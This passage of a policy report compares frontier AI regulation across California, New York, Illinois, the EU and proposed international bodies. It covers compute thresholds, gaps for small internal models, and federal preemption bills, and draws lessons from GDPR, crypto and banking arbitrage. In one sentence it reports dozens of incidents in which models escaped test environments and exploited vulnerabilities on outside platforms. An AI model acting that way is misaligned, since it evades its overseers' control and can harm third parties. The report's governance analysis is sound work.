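Hirshleifer also described best-shot goods, in which the largest single contribution sets the level for everyone, the reverse of weakest-link goods. Regulation works like a best-shot good when a developer sells one version of its model everywhere, because the rules of the strictest large market then determine how much testing the model gets. It does not work this way when a developer avoids strict markets or builds a separate version for them. Test results carry over between markets more easily than safeguards, because a company that finds a dangerous capability while testing for one regulator knows about it in every market.

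A strict rule also has to last, and a government that believes regulation is costing it the lead in AI will be tempted to loosen it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article, attacks that belief and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri identifies three assumptions behind it:

- **A lead gained by deregulating will last.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for that, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
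- **Rules slow developers down substantially.** Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often help companies. The article draws on research into environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness.
- **Being ahead makes a country safer.** Abiri argues that deregulation gives adversaries the same dangerous capabilities and rushes everyone toward systems they cannot control.

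If Abiri is right, a country can keep strict rules without waiting for its rivals, and a patchwork need not lead to uniformly weak rules. The evidence on cost is good enough to apply to today's frontier laws, which mostly require documents, tests and reports. It applies much less to a rule that deliberately slowed development, because a delay of a few months matters more at the AI frontier than in most polluting industries.

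If fast diffusion lets rivals catch up within months, a strict country gives up little by being careful, but it also soon faces equally capable models from developers that its rules may not reach. Abiri's article argues against deregulation rather than for a patchwork, and its argument would support a strict common rule just as well.

### A model that only one regime covers

Overlapping rules can cover one another's gaps, and Anthropic's figures provide an example. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Anthropic's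 Sam McCandlish. This matters because the state laws count reinforcement learning too.

A Claude model that used 5 × 10^25 operations, an invented figure consistent with Kaplan's statement, would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the upper-tier duties would apply once Anthropic offered it in Europe. But it would have used only half the computation that California, New York and Illinois require for a frontier model. Kaplan gives no lower bound, so some Claude models might also fall below the EU's threshold, and the upper-tier duties would then apply only if the Commission designated those models individually.

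The state laws can still apply to Anthropic as a company. Under California's definition, which the other two states share, a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, one model above 10^26. Kaplan's "most" leaves room for such models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more, and guesses about 3 × 10^26 for one version of Fable. If this outsider's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic must publish a safety framework and comply with all three states' laws once they are in force.

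This does less for the smaller model, because the main duties apply only to a developer's frontier models. The required framework, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal use all cover models above the threshold. Anthropic might apply the same framework to its smaller models, and its security measures probably protect them too, but the state laws do not require it to. The table uses 3 × 10^26 for the larger model.

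| Model | EU upper tier | California, New York and Illinois frontier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Released, 5 × 10^25 operations | Yes | No |
| Released, 3 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes |
| Internal use only, 5 × 10^25 operations | Usually not | No |
| Internal use only, 3 × 10^26 operations | Usually not | Yes |

Neither system covers a smaller model that its developer keeps for internal use, which could be a serious omission if that model is doing AI research.

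The omission is likely to grow. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, so a given level of ability takes less computation each year. Nesov guesses that methods available in 2026 get about three times as much from the same computation. At that rate, a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would now need only 10^26, and its successor would fall below the state threshold.

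When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, but the law he signed a year later kept the same computing threshold. A draft of New York's law covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. The legislature dropped that provision.

### The likely alternative

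Defenders of the patchwork compare it with what they expect would replace it, a weak rule or none, while most critics compare it with a strict rule that everyone follows.

The best evidence for this case is the 2025 dispute over a moratorium on state AI laws. The House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal frontier law to replace them. Congress dropped the provision, and California, New York and Illinois went on to legislate. The Stimson Center thought political polarization was more likely to leave AI unregulated than to produce a comprehensive law, and so far it has been right about Congress. CSIS adds that when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, no authority could have forced it to, and another company might have chosen differently.

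The opposing case's invented example of five developers shows how much depends on the odds. A rule that missed the dangerous fifth developer, which can stand for the patchwork, cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 13.5 to 11.8 percent. A strict common rule that halved all five risks would cut it to about 6.9 percent.

Suppose that giving up the patchwork leads either to that strict rule, with a risk of 6.9 percent, or to no rule, with a risk of 13.5 percent. Giving it up lowers the expected risk below the patchwork's 11.8 percent only if the chance of getting the strict rule is above about 26 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent should give up the patchwork, and someone who puts it at 10 percent should keep it.

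This sum makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the patchwork doesn't drive dangerous work to the fifth developer. If it does, it may be worse than no rule, and the argument fails. The second is that lawmakers must choose between state laws and a federal one, though state laws can remain in force while Congress writes a federal law. CSIS thinks state laws make a federal law easier to write, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft, which uses the same core measures, is some evidence for that. But the draft also requires audits, so the federal alternative need not be weak in every respect.

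### Rare catastrophes and weak rules

One objection is that governments can learn by trial and error only if some rules fail, and the failures that frontier laws exist to prevent are too harmful to allow many of them. If one rule leaves a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a better rule leaves 0.5 percent, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years is about 90 percent under the worse rule and 95 percent under the better one. A government that went ten years without a catastrophe would therefore have almost no evidence about which rule it had. And if a catastrophe did happen, the harm would spread beyond the state that tried the rule.

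Defenders can reply that governments should learn from smaller failures. The California governor's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce such evidence, because it requires companies to disclose how they manage risk and lets officials check those disclosures.

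The reply works only if regulators learn of the failures. The Hugging Face hack did not meet California's reporting threshold, so the state's reporting system would have missed the most instructive incident of the year. A second regime with a different definition could help here, because the EU counts a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident. Near-misses are also better evidence of whether companies follow their own procedures than of whether a rule would prevent an engineered pandemic.

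Critics also object that several weak rules do not add up to a strong one. All three state laws let a company decide how much risk is acceptable, so filing the same decision in three states does not make the model safer.

The best answer is that a developer has to obey all the rules at once, so each law adds requirements that the others lack. A company selling a large model worldwide faces Illinois's auditors, California's protection for whistleblowers and the Commission's power to take a model off the European market, a combination that no single government has enacted. This argument is persuasive for large models on sale in Europe and America, but it doesn't apply to the smaller internal model in the table, which none of these governments requires its developer to test.

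## The case for a shared minimum with national additions

A third group wants all countries to impose the same minimum duties against catastrophe and would let each country add whatever it likes. It cares less about how much national rules differ than about which parts differ. It most wants to close gaps like the one that leaves the smaller internal model outside every current law.

Supporters of a shared minimum argue that, because catastrophic harm crosses borders, all countries should agree on which developers the rules cover, how to test for dangerous capabilities, how to protect a model's parameters from theft, and which incidents companies must report. A duty to watermark AI-generated images, or a limit on chatbots for children, mostly affects people in the place that adopts it, so countries can set different rules on these without raising anyone's risk of catastrophe.

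In law, a floor is a minimum that other governments may exceed, and a ceiling is a limit on what they may add. A single law can set both by imposing a duty on developers and forbidding states to go further. A floor closes gaps because every developer has to meet it, including the riskiest. It does less to reduce duplication, since each national addition can require another filing.

### Arbitrage, fragmentation and clubs of countries

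*AI regulation: Competition, arbitrage and regulatory capture* (Lancieri et al., 2025) focuses on a trade-off that countries face when they regulate AI separately. Governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, and companies respond strategically, sometimes by trying to capture the regulator. Everyone involved then has to weigh regulatory arbitrage against regulatory fragmentation, in which differing rules split the market.

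Rules that apply based on where a developer operates make arbitrage easy, because the developer can move to a country with weaker rules. Rules that apply to anyone selling in a country push toward fragmentation. Once twenty countries have them, a developer faces twenty sets of demands and may build separate versions or leave some markets. A shared minimum is meant to soften this trade-off by making the rules uniform where arbitrage could be catastrophic and accepting a split market elsewhere.

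Lancieri and colleagues doubt that harmonization will go far, drawing on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. They expect efforts to harmonize to form around clubs of countries with similar interests, but they also expect high stakes and diverging interests to push countries toward isolationism. Their subject is economic competition, but the prediction also matters for safety because the United States and China produce most of the world's notable models, and a club of countries with similar interests is unlikely to include both.

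### Four designs for an international floor

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an international organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulation meets them. National regulators would oversee individual companies and models, much as they do under the international bodies for aviation and shipping. Certified countries would write the consequences of failing certification into their own trade law.

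If a country let developers train powerful models without any testing, the organization would refuse to certify it. Certified countries would stop importing goods and services that rely on that country's AI, and could stop selling advanced chips to it. A developer would gain little by moving there, because it would lose its customers and its hardware. A government that loosened its rules would therefore lose AI business instead of attracting it.

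The threat works well against a small haven but badly against a large economy, because cutting off the United States or China would hurt the countries doing it. An import ban also would not directly affect a model that a company uses only internally, although a chip ban would. The proposal covers civilian AI, not military projects.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes starting with national licensing and adding an international inspector. A government would first require developers to give notice of large training runs, then require a risk assessment before each run. It could eventually require approval before training and again before release. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate the chips it needs.

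An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor these national regimes. It could grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes, starting with shared evaluations and later inspecting data centers. To find a hidden training run, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with work its owner had not declared, but the test would not reveal what that work was. Countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

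Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods under one major nuclear export agreement has between six and 59 manufacturers. But the scheme assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on computing power, and Belfield says it would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly. Kaplan, of Anthropic, now attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Inspectors could still find a large data center, but they could infer less about a model's danger from the size of its training run.

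Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. In June 2026, after US export controls made Anthropic shut down two models, Prime Minister Mark Carney compared dependence on a few powerful models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Days later, at the G7 summit, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman proposed a forum where countries could set common standards. An OpenAI executive said Carney likened it to the Financial Stability Board (Hemmadi, 2026, The Logic).

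The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009. It recommends standards to national financial authorities and reviews how well members apply them, but it cannot punish a bank or a government. An AI board on that model could agree on a shared minimum quickly and would rely on its members to enforce it. The Canadian government has said more about the need for such a board than about its powers. Carney raised the idea with other leaders in September, and when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic legislation (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon said the world needs such a body very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

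*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that the European Union renewed its push for a global AI pact after the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. EU officials hope that a weakened President Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make a deal more likely. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argues that incidents like the Hugging Face hack often cross borders. There is no agreed text yet, so it is unclear whether the push would produce binding duties or a declaration.

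| Design | Who checks | What happens to a country below the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | An international organization certifies each country's regulation | Certified countries restrict AI imports from it and can refuse it chips |
| National licensing with an international inspector | National regulators license developers; an agency monitors the regulators | It cannot import advanced chips |
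| Technology Stability Board, if it follows the financial model | Members review one another | Criticism from other members |
| EU-backed global pact | Not settled | Not settled |

Some in the industry want a shared minimum that companies would administer themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to which laboratories would submit models 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). The body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. But it would be a self-regulatory organization, so the companies it oversaw would have a large say in how strict it was.

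### Preemption in the United States

A country can set a common minimum for its own developers without a treaty. In the United States, Congress can impose the same duties on every American developer and decide whether states may add to them. That makes the country a good test of whether uniform rules reduce frontier risk, and the answer depends heavily on what happens to state laws. Since late 2025, the federal government has tried three versions of preemption, in which a higher government's laws displace a lower one's.

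President Trump's executive order of December 2025 uses lawsuits and pressure over federal funding against state AI laws, but it puts no safety duties on frontier developers. If the lawsuits succeeded before Congress acted, they would remove binding state rules without putting a shared minimum in their place. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court to find that the Constitution or a federal statute overrides it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and that it has contested every federal preemption move since the order. California's frontier law remains in force.

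The Great American AI Act, the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have set a national minimum and limited what states could add. Roll Call reported that its ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models would have lasted three years and would not have affected laws on how people use or deploy them. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed two California laws that the ban would displace at least in part, one on summaries of training data and one on watermarks. Neither deals with catastrophic risk. But the draft would also have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with federal duties that state attorneys general could enforce.

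State enforcement of federal rules has some value because a state could still take a company to court if the federal regulator were lax. EU privacy law, by contrast, gives a single lead regulator most of the responsibility for a company's cross-border cases. State enforcement would not help if the federal text had a gap, because the states would be enforcing the same text.

The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted a similar bill with narrower preemption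 and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte, Trahan and their cosponsors partly followed that advice in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which reworks the draft's frontier provisions. According to Capitol Releases, the bill would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and its preemption is narrower than the draft's. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, also endorsed it and called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

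The FRONTIER Act is still partly a ceiling on state rules. Its sponsors want uniform national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those standards can stay uniform only if states cannot add to them. The federal floor would also be lower than California's in at least one respect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new regime.

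The bill may improve on every state law in how it decides which companies to cover. It bases coverage on how much a company spends on AI research and development, according to a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. A spending test can cover a major developer even if better algorithms bring its models below 10^26 operations. Whether it closes the gap for small internal models depends on which of a covered company's models the duties apply to.

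*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. One would require advanced AI developers to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits, a description that matches the FRONTIER Act. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

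| Measure | Duties on frontier developers | Effect on state laws | Floor or ceiling | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Lawsuits and pressure over funding | Neither; it would remove rules without replacing them | California's law still in force |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Frameworks, audits twice a year, fines of up to $1 million a day | Three-year ban on state laws about model development | Both | Sponsors reworked its frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act |
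| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | Narrower preemption | Both, with a narrower ceiling | Lapses in January unless Congress passes it first |

### How a ceiling can raise the risk

Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor under state legislation into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The June draft might have met that test for frontier safety on the day Congress passed it, since its audits and fines were tougher than those in any state law.

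The trouble would come later, once models had changed but the rule had stayed the same. In November, California's governor's office recommended testing models during training and capping recursive self-improvement. Both measures would regulate how companies develop models, so a three-year ban on state laws of that kind would probably have blocked them. States could still have set conditions on deployment, but those do little about a model that its developer never releases.

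Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent under today's rules and doubles each year as models improve, unless someone tightens the rules. Under a three-year ceiling that Congress never updates, the yearly risks are 0.5, 1 and 2 percent, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3.5 percent.

Now suppose Congress sets only a floor, and duplicate state rules distract safety staff, adding 0.1 percentage points to the risk each year. If a large state responds after the first year and stops the underlying risk from growing, the total risk over three years is about 1.8 percent. If no state responds, it is about 3.8 percent. The floor is the better choice if the chance of an effective state response is above roughly 15 percent.

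The calculation leaves out the possibility that Congress would tighten the rule, which would favor the ceiling. It also assumes that a state's rule changes what developers do everywhere, and most of the benefit would disappear without that wider effect.

Supporters of a ceiling also have a political argument. Congress has never passed a binding frontier law, and ending the patchwork may persuade industry and many Republicans to accept one. A strict federal rule with a ceiling could be safer than three state laws that let companies set their own thresholds. That bargain is reasonable if the federal duties are strict, the ceiling expires soon, and it blocks state rules only on matters those duties cover. The December order doesn't meet these conditions, because it targets state laws without putting anything in their place.

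### Rivals, delay and the lowest common standard

An international floor is much harder to build than a federal one. In September 2026, Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint statement at the UN calling for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). A floor without the United States, where most frontier models are trained, would miss most of the risk. The plans to enforce a floor through chips also need US participation, because the leading chip designers are based there.

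Supporters of a shared minimum answer that rivals can agree on narrow points that each sees as protecting itself. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, though it is not binding. Under a minimum limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, governments would give up less than under a common rule on privacy or speech. The EU is also betting that American policy will change, which is plausible after the midterms but uncertain because the president who rejected regulation remains in office.

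Delay may be the more serious problem. Belfield expects that building international institutions could take years or decades, and the nuclear regime did take decades. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board faster, within five months of its leaders' first crisis summit, partly by enlarging a forum that had existed since 1999. The network of government testing institutes could be a similar starting point for AI. But the G20 created its board after the crash, and an AI board created after an engineered pandemic would be too late for its main purpose. Countries would have to rely on national laws in the meantime, which is a reason not to suspend those laws during negotiations.

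Negotiators who need everyone's consent may also settle for what the least willing government will accept, and other governments may then treat that level as sufficient. Among the American states, Illinois offers some reassurance because it added yearly audits to the core it shares with California and New York. But New York weakened its own law to match California's.

A low floor would still help in countries that have no frontier rule, but it would change little where the most capable models are built. An international floor copied from the three state laws would also leave out smaller internal models, as those laws do. To cover them, the floor would need a definition that did not depend on computing power alone and a requirement that developers test these models before using them. Regulators would also need some way to check the results. In November, several civil society groups told EU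 leaders in an open letter, summarized by Uuk, that Europe's most demanding duties still rely on what companies declare about themselves.

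## Did firms pick lenient regulators in earlier digital markets?

The argument that fragmented rules raise frontier AI risk assumes that companies move to wherever the rules are weakest. Most frontier AI laws are less than 18 months old, so it is too early to tell whether developers do this. Privacy, cryptocurrency and banking have longer records of companies working across borders under national regulators of varying strictness. Some of these companies ended up under a lenient regulator, though not always because they sought one.

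### Privacy law and the Irish regulator

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its text is the same throughout the EU, but national authorities enforce it. To spare companies 27 investigations of the same conduct, the GDPR has a "one-stop shop" rule, under which the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads every cross-border case against that company. The main establishment is usually the company's central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices decides why and how the company processes personal data.

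The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities of other affected countries, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and several other large American companies have their main EU establishment in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads GDPR cases against them. Many of them arrived long before the GDPR. Google set up its European headquarters in Dublin in 2003 and Facebook did so in 2008. Ireland's low corporation tax and English-speaking workforce explain those choices better than its lenient privacy enforcement does.

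Two later changes look more deliberate. In January 2019 the French authority, CNIL, fined Google €50 million over the way it obtained consent for personalized advertising. CNIL could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about European users' data, so Google had no lead regulator. The next day, a change that Google had already announced made its Irish subsidiary responsible for that data, and the Irish commission became its lead regulator. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved more than 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent. The Irish contracts would have brought these users under the GDPR. Facebook said it would offer the same privacy controls everywhere, but these users could no longer rely on European law to enforce them.

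Enforcement from Dublin was slow. The Irish commission did not fine a large technology company in a cross-border GDPR case until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained in June 2013 about Facebook's transfers of European data to the United States, and the resulting fine came in May 2023. Litigation took up some of that decade, and the EU's highest court twice struck down the legal arrangements for such transfers.

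The Irish commission was a small office overseeing many giant companies, so it would have been slow even if it were strict, but its draft decisions were also milder than other authorities wanted. It proposed fining WhatsApp no more than €50 million, and the fine rose to €225 million after the Board intervened. In the transfers case, it proposed ordering Meta, Facebook's parent company, to stop the transfers without fining it. Other authorities objected, the Board required a fine, and the Irish commission set it at €1.2 billion, a record for the GDPR.

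The Board can normally step in only once the lead authority has produced a draft, so an authority that takes years over its drafts delays everyone else. Other regulators found two ways around this. The GDPR lets any authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used this power in 2023 to ban Meta's behavioral advertising, and then persuaded the Board to extend the ban across Europe. France used an older EU directive that has no one-stop shop and governs cookies, the small files that websites store on users' devices. In the same month that Ireland fined Twitter €450,000, CNIL fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. A year later it fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million. These cases covered only cookies and users in France, but they took far less time.

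Some small host countries imposed large fines, and leniency was not permanent. Luxembourg, where Amazon has its EU headquarters, fined the company €746 million in 2021, and Ireland fined TikTok €530 million in 2025. An EU regulation adopted in late 2025 will set deadlines for cross-border investigations from 2027, nearly nine years after the GDPR took effect.

### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

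Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to add entries to the currency's shared ledger, and the winners earn new coins. Miners need cheap electricity and an internet connection, and have no customers to be near. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the world's mining.

China banned Bitcoin mining in mid-2021, but its share of global mining was already falling. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* reports a drop from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. Over the same 19 months, the American share rose from 4.1 to 16.8 percent and Kazakhstan's from 1.4 to 8.2 percent. The ban cannot have caused these changes, although some miners may have expected it.

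Worldwide Bitcoin mining fell by 38 percent after China's crackdown, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. Leads Bitcoin Mining Following China's Ban*. By the end of August, China's measured share was zero and the US share was 35.4 percent, according to Forkast's *U.S. leads in Bitcoin mining as China's share drops to zero*.

Most of that jump in the American share could have happened without anyone moving. If every Chinese miner had stopped and no one had relocated, the world total would have shrunk by 46 percent, and the same American machines would have made up 16.8 / 54, or about 31 percent, of what was left. Better evidence comes from later that year, when total mining recovered. Spark's *Bitcoin Mining Geography*, a page by a Bitcoin company, dates a new record for total mining to December 2021. In January 2022 the American share was 37.84 percent, according to Cambridge Judge Business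 School's *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence*. The American share had more than doubled and the total was at least as big as before, so American mining had more than doubled in nine months. The shares do not show how much of the new capacity was Chinese machines and how much was new equipment.

By January, China's share was back at 21.11 percent, which the Cambridge researchers attribute to covert mining. Unless mining restarted from nothing within a few months, the earlier figure of zero probably reflected miners hiding their location. Either way, China still had nearly half as much mining as before the ban, so even a complete prohibition by a powerful government stopped only about half of it.

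Once China had banned mining, almost every other country was more lenient, so leniency alone cannot explain where miners went. The United States had cheap power in places such as Texas, along with reliable courts and investors. Kazakhstan had cheap coal power, but its grid soon ran short of electricity and the authorities rationed the supply to miners. Kazakhstan's share of mining in January was 13.22 percent.

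### Crypto exchanges and the European passport

A crypto exchange holds its customers' money and serves them online, so it can be based far from them. Binance, the largest, declined for years to say where its headquarters were. FTX moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in September 2021, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, praised the country's regulatory framework for crypto. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, it owed customers around the world about $8 billion. An American jury later convicted Bankman-Fried, and in 2023 Binance agreed to pay more than $4 billion to settle US charges over money laundering controls and sanctions. Being based abroad did not protect either company from American law, but the FTX case came after customers had lost access to their money.

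The European Union tried to prevent such failures with its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied to exchanges since the end of 2024. MiCA is a market-access rule because a company needs a license to serve customers in the EU. But any of the 27 national regulators can grant the license, which is then valid throughout the EU.

The license requirement pushed many companies out. Turner (2026), in *Europe's Crypto Reset Is Underway*, reports that more than 3,000 crypto firms had registered in the EU under the old national rules, but only 244 had a license by May 2026. The article promotes one of the licensed firms, and the larger number probably includes many firms that were inactive or registered in several countries, so the true fall was probably less steep. Even Binance was winding down its EU services as the final deadline approached, though it may not have left completely.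 In October 2026, Euronews' *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (2026) reported that regulators were still asking about its activities.

The passport gave the remaining companies a reason to look for an easy regulator. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, anticipated this. Sikder (2024) reports in *ESMA Warns on Non-EU Crypto Venues* that in July 2024 ESMA warned about firms that might get a European license for a brokerage while keeping the trading venue behind it outside the EU. In January 2025, ESMA (2025) told national regulators how to handle applications, with the stated aim of preventing regulatory arbitrage.

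By then Malta had begun issuing licenses. Several large exchanges, including OKX and Crypto.com, got theirs in January 2025, within weeks of the rules taking effect. CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* reports a regulatory official's doubts that one of the EU's smallest countries could check each applicant properly while approving so many licenses so quickly.

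In July 2025, ESMA published a review of the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) by a committee of other regulators. The committee found that the MFSA had enough staff and expertise but only partially met expectations on licensing, because some "material issues" were still unresolved when it granted a license, according to BusinessNow.mt. Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* reports that the committee could not see why the MFSA had not made the company fix its main deficiencies before licensing it. MFSA (2025) stressed that it was "largely meeting expectations" overall and that Malta had regulated crypto firms since 2018. That head start is another possible reason exchanges chose Malta, since a regulator that already knows a company can approve it faster without being careless.

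ESMA can recommend improvements, but only Malta can withdraw a Maltese license. In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly, and the French regulator said it might refuse to recognize some licenses issued in other EU countries. The European Commission proposed central supervision that December. As with privacy, the EU had written one set of rules for all its members and left a single national regulator to apply them on behalf of the rest, and other countries began to object within a year.

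### Bank lending, the best-measured comparison

Each of these cases involves a few companies, and it is hard to separate the effect of weak rules from that of low taxes or cheap power. Banking research can separate them better because it covers many countries over many years. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) tracked lending and investment by banks from 26 mostly rich countries into 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. It measured the strictness of each country's rules using three worldwide surveys of bank regulators.

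Their main model explains how fast a home country's bank claims on another country grow in a given year:

growth = a + b₁ × (strictness at home) + b₂ × (strictness abroad) + other factors

The other factors include income, population, distance, a shared language, the quality of legal institutions, and fixed effects for each country and year. If banks move money to escape regulation, b₁ should be positive, because strict rules at home push money out, and b₂ negative, because strict rules abroad keep it away. The roughly 14,000 observations fit this pattern for limits on what banks may do, capital requirements and the power of the supervisor. The results for audits and disclosure had the same signs but were weaker in some versions of the model.

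Claims grew by 2.89 percent a year on average. Other things being equal, growth was 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the country with the loosest limits on banks' activities than in the country with the tightest. If claims on the strictest country grew at the average rate, they would be about a third larger after ten years, while claims on the loosest would be about two-thirds larger. A difference of one standard deviation in supervisory power went with a change of a little over one point a year. But growth varied widely from case to case, with a standard deviation of more than 11 points, so rules had a steady influence on where banks lent but were not the main one.

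Banks also moved their operations. Among 301 large banks, those from strict countries were more likely to own a subsidiary abroad and more likely to have one where the rules were light. A subsidiary operates under the host country's rules, whereas lending directly from headquarters often remains subject to the home country's.

Lighter rules had a much stronger effect on inflows when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. In a simpler model of total inflows, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' rights went with about six percentage points of extra inflow growth a year, more than twice the difference between countries with the loosest and tightest limits on bank activities. Houston and colleagues conclude that lax rules without sound institutions do not attract large flows, which reduces but does not remove the concern about a race to the bottom.

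Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a government that is losing bank business may loosen its rules to win it back. To address this, the researchers looked at changes in rules as well as their levels. They also used traits such as latitude and ethnic diversity to predict a country's rules, assuming that these traits affect lending only through regulation. The results remained similar. The assumption is questionable because latitude is also correlated with wealth and trade, and the paper itself says that the problem of reverse causation is hard to eliminate.

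*Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) found a similar pattern in 916 cross-border takeovers between 1995 and 2012. Buyers tended to come from countries with stronger rules than those in the countries of the banks they bought. Karolyi later wrote that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may be no cause for concern. A bank from a strict country may bring better practices to the bank it buys, or it may use the purchase to take risks that its own regulator forbids. The direction of the deals is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is happening.

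### When moving was worth it

| Case | What moved | How far and how fast | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | Legal responsibility for European users' data | To the Irish regulator, in a day | The Board's binding decisions; France's cookie law |
| Facebook, 2018 | Contracts of more than 1.5 billion users outside Europe | Out of the GDPR's reach, within weeks | Nothing |
| Bitcoin mining, 2021 | Machines, or investment in new ones | US share from 16.8 to 37.84 percent in nine months | Supply of electricity; covert mining in China |
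| Crypto exchanges | Headquarters and trading venues | To the Bahamas and other light jurisdictions, within months | US prosecutions; the EU's license requirement |
| Exchanges licensed in Malta | The choice of licensing authority | Access to 27 countries from January 2025 | Peer review, without power to withdraw the license |
| Bank lending, 1996–2007 | Loans and subsidiaries | Up to 2.25 points a year faster growth under the loosest activity limits | Weak legal institutions in many lenient countries |

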